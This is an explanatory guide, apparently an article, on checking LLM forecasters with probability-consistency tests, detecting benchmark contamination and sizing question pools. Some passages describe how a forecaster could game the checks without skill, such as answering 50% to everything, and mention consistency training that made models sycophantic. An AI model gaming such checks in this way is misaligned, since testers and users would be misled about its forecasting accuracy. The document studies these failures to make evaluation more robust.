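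A tester shouldn't discard questions because of a membership score alone. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that proving a model was trained on a text requires comparable texts that the model certainly hasn't seen, and those are hard to find for a finished model. Even a perfect method would show only that the model had read the question, and models usually learn the outcome from ordinary news instead.

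### Looking for the text of the questions

A tester can check for question leakage by giving the model the opening words of a question and asking it to write the rest. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) does this twice for each item, once with a prompt that names the dataset and once with a general prompt. If the completion is much closer to the original when the prompt names the dataset, the model has probably seen the dataset.

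A model can often complete a forecasting question it has never seen. After "Will Australia's GDP grow by at least", most models would produce a percentage and a deadline. The tester should therefore also give the model newly written questions in the same style, and look for unusual details that it completes only in the published ones, such as an odd threshold or an unexpected resolution source. A model that fails to complete the published questions may still have trained on them.

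Publishers can also add a marker when they release a test. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, puts a long random string in each task file. If a model can reproduce the string, the string was in its training data. Honest developers can also use the string to filter out the files. But it can't identify copies of the questions posted without it, and a developer who wants to train on the test can delete it.

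A watermark in the wording is harder to remove. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) has a language model reword each question using a secret statistical preference for certain words, then tests whether another model has picked up that preference. The test produces a p-value, the probability of finding a trace at least that strong if the model had never trained on the questions. Testers have to verify the tuples again after rewording, because it can change a deadline or break a negation.

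If the training corpus is public, the tester can search it. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's corpus for 14-word passages from Federal Reserve documents, using only passages that no earlier Federal Reserve document contained. They found such passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none of those released from 2023 onwards. A match proves that the words were in the corpus, though they may have come from a news article quoting the document. Few leading models have a public corpus, so testers can rarely use this method.

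### Signs in the consistency scores

Outcome leakage produces extreme answers and low violations. To detect it, the tester compares past and open events of the same relation type, recording the share of answers below 0.05 or above 0.95 and the average violation for each group. The frequentist score is useful here because it allows for the smaller gaps that forecasters produce near 0 and 1 even when they haven't seen the outcomes.

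This pattern can also appear when the past events were easier to predict. The outcomes help distinguish the two explanations. If a forecaster gives 97% to each of 200 independent events, about six should not happen. If all 200 happen, which has a probability of 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, under those forecasts, the stated probabilities were too low. The model may have memorized the outcomes, or it may be too cautious. In the second case, its confident forecasts of open events should also turn out right more often than stated.

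If leaked information affects the model's answer to only one wording of a question, the answers will show a large consistency violation. The tester can reword the version that got a moderate probability in plainer language, closer to a headline, and check whether the probability moves close to 0 or 1, whichever matches the outcome.

### Comparing published tuples with fresh ones

The most direct test for leaked questions compares a model's consistency violations on published tuples with its violations on new ones. The tester writes a new tuple to match each published one in topic, relation type and time to resolution, using the same instructions and verification for both. All the events should be unresolved, so that outcomes can't affect the result. The model answers both sets on the same days.

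The tester also needs a model released before the published set. That model can't have seen either set, so any gap between its scores on the two sets comes from differences between the tuples. In this invented example, both models answer 200 matched pairs, each about a different news story. A tuple fails if its arbitrage score is at least 0.01.

| | Both fail | Only the published tuple fails | Only the fresh tuple fails | Neither fails |
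|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 26 | 22 | 40 | 112 |
| Older model | 32 | 28 | 40 | 100 |

The new model fails 48 published tuples (24%) and 66 fresh ones (33%), a gap of 9 percentage points. Only the pairs with different results contribute to the gap, and its standard error is

√(40 + 22 − (40 − 22)²/200) / 200 = 0.039.

The 95% interval is 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or from 1.4 to 16.6 points. Taken alone, this looks like evidence that the model has trained on the published tuples.

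But the older model also does 6 points better on the published tuples (30% against 36%, standard error 0.041). Subtracting that gap from the original one leaves 3 points. If the two gaps are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.039² + 0.041²) = 0.057, and the 95% interval runs from −8 to 14 points. So two thirds of the original gap also appears in a model that can't have seen the tuples, and the remaining third could be due to chance.

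The result also doesn't show that the new model is free of contamination. By the rule Zhang and Stadie use, the smallest effect a test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors, which is about 16 points here. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 2,000 pairs. Averaging several answers to each question would reduce that number, and so would measuring the size of each violation instead of scoring it pass or fail.

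Even a clear gap after subtraction could have an innocent cause:

- The published events may have become easier for the new model, whose training data is more recent. Matching on current market prices as well as topic helps with this.
- The fresh tuples may contain more mistakes, and a more careful model may be more likely to notice them. An audit of both sets can check this.
- The new model may find the wording of one set more familiar, for example if an earlier model from the same company wrote it.
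- The new model may have read human forecasts of the published questions and adjusted them consistently. This is contamination, but not training on the tuples.

Finding no gap between the two sets doesn't rule out targeted training on the rules of probability, because such training can improve performance on both sets equally.

### What to do with each finding

A discarded tuple has to go for every forecaster in the comparison, and a re-dated one needs verifying again.

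| Finding | Discard, re-date or report |
|---|---|
| The answer was public before the model's release | Re-date if the event can happen again; otherwise discard |
| Only one answer could have become certain by the test date | Discard, or re-date so that both answers are possible |
| A retrieved page reveals the answer | Discard the forecasts and rerun with pages stored before the outcome, or re-date |
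| A retrieved page has later information but not the answer | Rerun without the page and report how much the scores change |
| The model recalls specific details of the outcome | Discard every tuple that uses the event |
| Yes/no recall is better than that of a model that can't know | Report it, and take the main score from events after the model's release |
| Performance falls gradually across the cutoff | Keep the questions and report that honest recent knowledge could explain the fall |
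| Performance jumps at the cutoff | Discard the events before it, and re-date where possible |
| No jump at the cutoff | Report the smallest jump the test could have detected |
| A high membership score and no other sign | Keep the questions; at most, mention the score |
| The model reproduces unusual details or a planted marker | Write fresh tuples for the main score and report the published ones separately |
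| Answers near 0 or 1 with few violations, on past events only | Report past and open events separately, and discard the past ones if recall questions confirm a leak |
| Fewer violations on published tuples, also in an older model | Keep both sets and report that the published one is easier |
| Fewer violations on published tuples, beyond the older model's gap | Use the fresh tuples for the main score and report the gap with its interval |

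## Whether a consistency score reflects forecasting skill, before and after training on it

A consistency score can stand in for accuracy only if forecasters with fewer violations also tend to have better Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues tested this on events that had resolved by late August 2024. Nearly every forecaster answered 5,000 tuples, with 200 from forecasting platforms and 300 from news articles for each of the ten relation types. The researchers correlated the forecasters' average violations with their Brier scores. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

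| Relation type | Arbitrage, platform | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, platform | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
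| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Consistency on Cond checks, measured by the arbitrage score, has a correlation with forecasting accuracy of 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. CondCond and And also correlate well with accuracy on both sets. Negation has a correlation of 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the more accurate forecasters were, if anything, slightly worse at making the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. The average over all ten types is 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions, lower than for Cond alone. This is a reason for testers who want a stand-in for accuracy to give conditional checks more weight, although the highest of ten correlations tends to somewhat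 overstate the true relationship.

The scoring rule also matters. On platform questions, the ExpEvidence check goes from 0.20 under the arbitrage score to 0.77 under the frequentist score, and the But check goes from 0.20 to 0.67. One likely reason is that the arbitrage score weighs answers near 0 and 1 so heavily that a few extreme tuples can dominate a forecaster's average.

### How much the correlations prove

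Thousands of tuples make each forecaster's violation score precise, but the precision of a correlation across forecasters is limited by the number of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues had 15 and left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B answering without written reasoning. They did this to be fair, because including a forecaster that is both terrible and inconsistent would have strengthened their case. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% interval around the overall figure of 0.62 would run from 0.13 to 0.87, and the one around 0.49 from −0.06 to 0.81. The interval for Cond on platform questions would still be well above zero (0.76 to 0.97). For negation on news questions, it would run from −0.75 to 0.21, so the negative correlation may be due to chance.

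The forecasters weren't independent either, so the true intervals are wider. They came from nine versions of models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and six of these versions appear twice, once answering directly and once after reasoning in writing.

General ability may explain the correlations, because a better model may be both more accurate and more consistent without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues therefore correlated the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that doesn't test forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The overall arbitrage score correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores than the MMLU error rates did, but the frequentist score correlated clearly more strongly (0.85 and 0.66).

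How much a consistency score tells us about forecasting, beyond general ability, depends on a third correlation, between violations and exam errors. If that correlation were 0.8 (an invented figure), the correlation between arbitrage scores and Brier scores among equally able models would fall to about 0.36 on platform questions and 0.34 on news questions. The score would still carry some information about forecasting in particular, but much less than you would infer from the raw correlations.

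Other evidence is mixed. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 among 15 models, which supports the link for stock returns, but Paleka and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases. All these figures come from models that happened to differ in consistency, so they don't show whether making a model more consistent will make it more accurate.

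### How to pass without skill

Any consistent set of forecasts is a weighted average of possible futures, and the rules of probability allow any weights. Forecasting skill consists of choosing good weights, so a forecaster without skill can pass every check in many ways. Answering 50% to everything passes seven of the ten relation types and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. The table shows two equally uninformed forecasters that pass all ten. One puts all the weight on a single future, in which P happens and Q doesn't (except in the Consequence row, where P implies Q and both happen), and answers 1 or 0 accordingly. The other treats every base question as an independent coin flip and calculates its answers to the combined questions from that.

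| Relation type | One imagined future | Independent coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 = 1 | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence | 1 ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| AndOr | 1 + 0 = 0 + 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.75 |
| But | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| Cond | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| CondCond | 1 × 0 × (any answer) = 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
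| ExpEvidence | 1 = (any answer) × 0 + 1 × 1 | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 |

The forecaster that always answers 50% has arbitrage scores of 0.170 for But, 0.069 for Cond, 0.185 for CondCond and zero for the other seven types, averaging 0.042 over all ten. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged about 0.06 on both question sets, so by this measure a forecaster that never reads the question is more consistent than a reasoning model. It also fails fewer tuples, 30% compared with about 46% for o1-mini on platform questions.

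The three types that this forecaster fails also have the highest arbitrage correlations on news questions. Hedging may explain the match. A weak model that stays near 50% does well on Negation or Paraphrase despite its poor Brier score, which lowers the correlation for those types, but staying near 50% doesn't work as well on Cond.

A forecaster that answers from an imagined future passes all ten types as long as it uses the same future in every session, and limiting answers to between 0.001 and 0.999 doesn't change that. But its forecasts are much less accurate. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the forecaster instead imagines a future at random, with a 70% chance that the event happens in it, and answers 0 or 1 accordingly, it is wrong with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Each wrong answer scores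 1, so the expected Brier score is 0.42, exactly double that of the honest forecast. The score doubles for any other probability too.

Adding But, Cond and CondCond to a test isn't enough either. The coin-flip forecaster gets a perfect score on all ten types by recognizing the words "both", "either" and "given", but its Brier score on the base questions is 0.25. A language model is unlikely to behave this way by accident, though training that rewards only low violations could produce this behavior.

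### Repairing forecasts one rule at a time

Paleka and colleagues tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes the related questions that complete a tuple, and gets a probability for each from an ordinary model. It then finds the consistent prices that a bettor would move the market to, and answers with the original question's price. If the model gives 0.60 for an event and 0.55 for its negation, ArbitrageForecaster gives about 0.53 for the event.

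The repair doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it uses. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The repair combines 0.5 and 0.6 into about 0.55 for the original question, and 0.6 and 0.7 into about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. To close the remaining gap, the researchers applied the procedure again to the repaired forecaster, up to four times. With all ten relation types, four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question even on GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only a few combinations.

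The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average arbitrage scores on the news questions before and after four rounds of repair. In the last column, each round uses the ExpEvidence rule with a new related question.

| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and Paraphrase | ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
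| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| CondCond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| All ten types | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Repairing on negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, from 0.036 to 0.004, but Cond violations more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Someone who tested this forecaster only on negation pairs would have concluded that it had improved greatly. Its average violation over all ten types was slightly higher than that of the forecaster that answers 50% to everything.

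Negations of combined questions may be the cause. Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.20 and "both P and Q" 0.10, which is sensible. Asked whether at least one of the two will fail to happen, it answers 0.40 instead of 0.90. The repair then raises "both" to 0.29, which makes the negation pair consistent but breaks the And and Cond checks, because "both" is now more probable than P alone.

The other two single-rule repairs did better. Repairing on paraphrases amounts to averaging the model's answers to several wordings of the question, which usually helps a noisy forecaster. Repairing on ExpEvidence brings in new considerations through a second question, Q. If the model gives P a probability of 0.50, but its answers for "P given Q", "P given not Q" and Q imply 0.60, the repaired forecast ends up between the two. After four rounds of this repair, the average violation was lower on all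 ten relation types, and the Brier score had fallen to 0.173.

This is the most encouraging of the results, but Paleka and colleagues don't count it as clear evidence, and they report no reliable gain in accuracy from any of the repairs. The gain here could come from thinking about related questions and have little to do with consistency, so they suggest a comparison with a model that thinks about the same questions before it answers. The share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%, although the average violation fell.

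### Training for consistency and accuracy together

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do the repair. A GPT-5.1 forecaster with news search first answers a ForecastBench question and about six related ones, and explains each answer. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts and explanations and gives a new probability for each question. Training penalized the smaller model about equally for its Brier score on the original questions, for consistency violations, and for moving far from the first forecasts. The last two penalties also covered the related questions, whose outcomes the training didn't use.

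On questions published after Qwen's release, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Violations fell by 89% on negations, 90% on partitions and 83% on ladders. The researchers also tried simpler methods and versions of their own method with one part removed. The table shows the percentage change from the raw forecasts, so negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition violations | Ladder violations |
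|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method with ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
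| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Forecasts pulled towards their group's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Forecasts pushed towards 0 or 1 | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

The second row matters most for interpreting a consistency score. Without the consistency penalty, the model was about as accurate as with the full method (the difference is well within chance, p = 0.70) but had several times as many violations left. Without the explanations, it was almost as consistent as with the full method but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty improved consistency, and training on outcomes and reasoning improved accuracy. Once developers can adjust the two separately, readers can no longer tell from a low violation score which one they worked on.

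Across the raw forecasts and all ten methods, the rank correlation between Brier score and violations of negations and partitions is only about 0.22. It is this low largely because of one method, GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule, which had perfect consistency but the worst Brier score. Without that method, the correlation is 0.60. So most of the methods improved both measures, but the exception is also the easiest and most obvious way to get a perfect consistency score.

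Yuan and colleagues tested the model on new events, but only with the three relation types they had trained it on. Their results therefore don't show whether the model learned to keep its probabilities consistent in general or learned three specific corrections. This gap is serious, given what happened to Cond when Paleka and colleagues repaired forecasts on negation. Conditional questions about the same events would help to fill it.

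### Why perfect consistency can leave accuracy unchanged

Every inconsistent set of forecasts has a consistent alternative that gets a better Brier score whatever happens. Yet forcing forecasts to be consistent often does little for accuracy. The guarantee covers the average score over all the questions in the set, and a user may care about only one of them.

If the probabilities given to an event and its negation add up to 1 + g, subtracting g/2 from each improves their average Brier score by exactly g²/4, whether or not the event happens. For a gap of 0.10, the usual threshold for a failed check, the improvement is 0.0025. Many failed checks therefore reflect only a very small loss of accuracy.

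In Yuan and colleagues' data, the mean squared gap on negation pairs was 0.0468, so this repair lowers the Brier score, averaged over the original questions and their negations, by 0.0117. The raw forecaster scored 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on the negations. After the repair, both scores must equal (0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0117 = 0.1524, because any error on an event is an equal error on its negation. The score therefore gets slightly worse on the original questions and improves only on the negations.

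Splitting the gap equally treats both answers as equally trustworthy, but they weren't. The trained model could use the explanations to assess which answer had better support. It lowered the score on the original questions to 0.138 and on the negations to 0.141.

### Consistency as a by-product of better forecasting

Training on outcomes alone can also make a forecaster more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster8B, a small model that its developers trained on about 50,000 questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded it for right answers and well-judged confidence, never for consistency. On the 2028 checks from Paleka and colleagues, it improved by 44% on arbitrage metrics and 19% on frequentist ones. (Its overall arbitrage score fell by only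 15%, so the 44% presumably averages over the relation types in a different way.)

Yuan and colleagues' model without the consistency penalty fits the same pattern, with violations down by 37% to 52%. In both cases the consistency score improved because the forecasts did, as a tester would want. Training on outcomes is also an established way to improve accuracy. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an ensemble of seven trained models reached a Brier score of 0.190 and significantly outperformed much larger frontier models.

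Outcomes are slow to arrive, though, and those for forecasts about 2040 are years away. This makes consistency attractive as a training signal, and several papers from 2026 propose using it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models on groups of related answers as well as single ones. They describe three ways: allow only models that satisfy the rules, add a penalty for breaking them, or pull the model towards the nearest consistent version of itself. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit from their linear program as a reward for a whole set of answers. This reward is exact, so it may be less noisy than one that another model estimates. Paleka and colleagues imagine training a model repeatedly on its own repaired forecasts, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from its own games.

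Pres and colleagues want developers to keep training on ground truth while they train for consistency, to prevent trivial solutions. The true probabilities give the best expected Brier score and also satisfy every consistency rule, so adding a consistency penalty to the Brier score doesn't change which forecasts are best. With the penalty alone, the coin-flip forecaster scores as well as one that gives the true probabilities. Questions without outcomes can't be given a Brier score, which leaves only the penalty, so Yuan and colleagues also tied their related questions to the original forecasts.

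*Revealed Rationality* proposes a similar penalty but says it should not be a standalone objective. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user). Researchers had set up those models to study the problem, so this may not happen in ordinary training. But it shows that rewarding consistency between answers does not determine which answer the model will settle on.

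### A better forecaster or a spoiled measure

One view of a model that has learned to pass consistency tests is that it has learned something true. Probabilities should add up, and people who rely on forecasts need them not to contradict each other. Learning this no more spoils the test than learning algebra spoils an algebra test. The gain on negations in Yuan and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since the model became more accurate on questions whose outcomes it had never trained on. So does an experiment that *Revealed Rationality* cites, in which models trained to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule also did better on new tasks.

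The other view is that training on consistency checks defeats their purpose. Testers use a consistency score mainly because they can't yet check the forecasts themselves. Before such training, the score is informative because a good understanding of the world tends to make forecasts both accurate and consistent. A model trained directly on the checks can become consistent without that understanding. Paleka and colleagues themselves describe this danger as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it.

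The two views are compatible. Consistency is worth having, and a developer who can train for it without losing accuracy should do so. After that training, though, the score should count as a property of the product, like its speed, and not as evidence that its forecasts for 2040 are any good. The experiments so far support discounting the score in this way, because the repair on negation and the instruction to satisfy every rule both improved the consistency they targeted but made the forecasts worse. However, these experiments are few and small, and they mostly cover three or four simple rules. Nobody has yet trained a strong forecaster on all ten types with outcomes included and then tested it on rules that were not in its training.

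### Checking accuracy on resolved questions

The first safeguard is to report, next to every consistency score, a Brier score on questions that resolved after the model's release. Short-term questions can't replace long-range ones, but they show when a forecaster has lost accuracy in becoming more consistent. Where possible, the tester should compare the model with its earlier version on the same questions.

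Repairing on negation worsened the Brier score by 0.016, and reliably detecting a change of that size takes about 300 independent questions. This estimate assumes that the old and new answers differ by about 10 percentage points on events near 50%, which gives the difference in squared error a standard deviation of about 0.10 per question. For reliable detection, the change has to be 2.8 standard errors, which requires (2.8 × 0.10/0.016)² ≈ 306 questions.

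A Brier score of 0.25 is too easy a standard. In the question set that Bosse and colleagues generated, about 29% of events happened, so a forecaster that always answered 29% would have scored 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206. The tester should also report accuracy separately for base questions and for the negations and combinations derived from them, to show whether accuracy improved on the questions users ask. This needs no extra research, because the outcomes of the derived questions follow from those of the base questions.

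### Checking that the forecasts are informative

A tester can check for uninformative forecasts before any event resolves. The simplest check is how much the answers to unrelated base questions vary. The forecaster that always says 50% and the coin-flip forecaster show no variation. The forecaster with an imagined future answers only 0 or 1, which is implausibly certain for events years away.

The spread of the answers also helps to tell real gains from hedging. If training moves every answer a third of the way towards 50%, then 0.60 and 0.55 on a negation pair become 0.567 and 0.533, and the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10 without any new insight. The tester can pull the old version's answers towards 50% until their spread matches the new version's, then score them again. Only improvement over that adjusted score counts as a real gain. The tester has to repeat this for each relation type,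 because the same shift makes answers less consistent on some of them. For example, consistent answers of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30 to a Cond tuple become 0.50, 0.567 and 0.367, and the third answer no longer equals the product of the first two, which is 0.283.

A wide spread of forecasts doesn't prove skill, because a forecaster could assign random probabilities to possible futures and derive consistent answers from them. Comparing its answers with current market prices would reveal the lack of skill, as long as the forecaster can't look up the prices.

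### Keeping relation types out of training

The last safeguard is to test rules that the developer didn't train on. The developer should choose these held-out rules before training starts and publish results for both sets. Cond should be held out, because it tracked accuracy best and because the negation repair damaged it. Closely related rules should be either all trained on or all held out. CondCond adds one step to Cond, so a model trained on Cond will probably improve on CondCond without having learned anything more general.

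An outside tester usually doesn't know what a developer trained on and should assume that the training data included all ten published types of check. Questions about the order of events, or about several hidden causes, use the same laws of probability in less familiar forms. Paleka et al. and *Revealed Rationality* both suggest also having a second model search for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. The tester still has to verify the tuples it finds.

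Held-out types lose their value once developers know them. A tester can delay this by publishing only the scores for those types, not the tuples or rules, and by drawing from a pool large enough that nobody can reconstruct the rules from a few leaked examples.

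## How large the pool must be, and when to renew it

There seems to be no published rule for how many tuples a consistency test needs. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 for 2028 without deriving the number from a target. For ordinary tests, Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of mathematical puzzles with over 10¹⁵ possible problems per task, so that a model should almost never be given the same one twice. The sizes below are therefore new calculations from general statistical formulas, and some of their inputs are assumptions that a tester should replace with measurements.

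### Telling two forecasters apart

Suppose two forecasters fail a share a and a share b of all tuples. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each must answer

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

independent tuples. For failure rates of 40% and 30%, this is 7.84 × 0.45/0.01, or about 350. The number falls if both forecasters answer the same tuples and tend to fail the same ones. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their failures.

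| Failure rates | Tuples per forecaster, separate sets | Tuples, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 350 | 180 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | 620 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 230 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

A test that is large enough for today's forecasters may be too small for better ones. Small tests are common in forecasting research. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared the accuracy of five ways to organise a team of AI agents on 100 Polymarket questions, and found no significant difference between any two of them after correcting for multiple comparisons.

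Tuples that share base questions count for less, because one bad answer can spoil several of them. If tuples come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n tuples are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the 2028 set, one tuple of each of the ten types uses 18 base questions in total (one each for Negation, Paraphrase and Consequence, three for CondCond and two for each of the rest). With 300 tuples of each type, that makes 5,400 uses of 900 base questions, or six uses each. At an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, and the 3,000 tuples are worth about 1,500.

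Even this estimate is optimistic, because most tuples contain two base questions and so overlap with about ten others rather than five. The average over all tuple types is nine. If every overlapping pair has the full correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8 and the set is equivalent to about 1,070 independent tuples.

If each forecaster is tested on a separate set of 1,500 independent tuples, a tester can reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points between forecasters that fail around 40% of the time. For a single relation type, with 300 tuples, the smallest difference the tester can reliably detect is about 11 points. Ranking forecasters on each type therefore requires a much larger set than reporting only the average.

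### Tuples that a model has practised on

A developer may have trained on tuples from the same pool as the test. Let S be the number of possible tuples and T the number that the developer drew at random. One draw misses a particular tuple with probability 1 − 1/S, so all T draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵀ, which is close to exp(−T/S). The model has therefore already seen a share of about

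1 − exp(−T/S)

of any new test. *BeyondBench* uses the same formula to estimate how much of a benchmark has turned up in training data. To keep the share below 5%, T/S has to be below 0.051, which means that the pool must be about 20 times as large as the training set.

For 100,000 training tuples, the pool needs about two million tuples. About 2,000 base questions are enough, because they form 1,999,000 pairs. But each training tuple uses two base questions, so the model has been trained on each of the 2,000 events about 100 times. It may have learned a fixed probability for each event, which it can then apply to combinations it has never seen.

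To keep 95% of the events themselves unseen, the pool would need 200,000/0.051, or about 3.9 million, base questions. No source of real events supplies that many. A tester should therefore count the events the developer can't have seen, rather than the tuples. The practical way to get such events is to write new ones.

Filtering for relevance also shrinks the pool. If one pair in ten passes, as in Paleka and colleagues' pipeline, 2,000 base questions provide only about 200,000 usable pairs. After 100,000 draws, the model would have seen 39% of a new test, compared with 5% without filtering. Keeping that share below 5% would take about 6,200 base questions.

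The formula assumes that the generator produces every tuple equally often. Srivastava and colleagues point out that real training data contains duplicates and over-represents popular sources, which makes overlap more likely. Their own count of 10¹⁵ can also include duplicates, because it multiplies the number of possible settings by the number of possible random seeds, and two seeds can produce the same problem.

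A tester can estimate the effective size of a pool by counting repeats. If m generated tuples contain d matching pairs, the pool behaves like one with about m²/(2d) equally likely tuples. For example, 25 matching pairs among 10,000 tuples suggest an effective size of two million. The tester should count two tuples as a match if they ask about the same events, even if the wording differs.

### Scores that developers use again and again

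Developers also try many variants of a forecaster on the same test and keep the best. Suppose a developer fixes k variants before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The chance that any of the k measured failure rates is wrong by more than e is at most 2k exp(−2e²n). To keep this chance below d, the test needs

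n ≥ ln(2k/d) / (2e²)

independent tuples. With e and d both at 0.05, one variant needs about 740 tuples, 1,000 variants need 2,100 and a million need 3,500. Extra variants cost little because the number grows only with the logarithm of k.

This no longer holds when the developer uses earlier scores to choose the next variant. Blum and Hardt show why with a simple attack on a competition in which entrants predict hidden yes/no labels. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that are at least half right and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

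With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 labels, the combined list should get about 61% of those labels right, but it would get only 50% right on any new labels. If the attacker had fixed 1,001 lists in advance, all their scores would have been within 3.6 percentage points of their true accuracy with 95% probability. The combined list is off by 11 points because the attacker built it from information about this test.

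*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) works out how fast the required sample grows with the number of scores, m. If the variants are all fixed in advance, it grows with log m. If each variant can depend on earlier scores and the tester publishes plain averages, it can grow in proportion to m. Adding random noise to the published scores reduces this to roughly the square root of m. If the developer adapts only r times, with any number of variants in each round, the requirement is about r log m.

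These results leave out constant factors, so they don't give an exact number of tuples. But a tester can calculate how many tuples are needed if every round uses new ones. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants in 20 rounds of 50. Keeping all 1,000 errors below 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 2,100 new tuples per round, or about 42,000 in total. Testing all 1,000 variants in a single round would take only about 2,100.

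Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. An attacker then learns little from most submissions. If the margin is five percentage points, a failure rate that starts at 50% can improve at most ten times. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the rule to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed.

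A consistency test can't use the Ladder unless its tuples are secret. In a Kaggle competition, the organiser holds the labels, so entrants need the organiser to score their answers. A consistency test has no labels, so anyone with the tuples can compute the violations and try any number of variants without the tester knowing.

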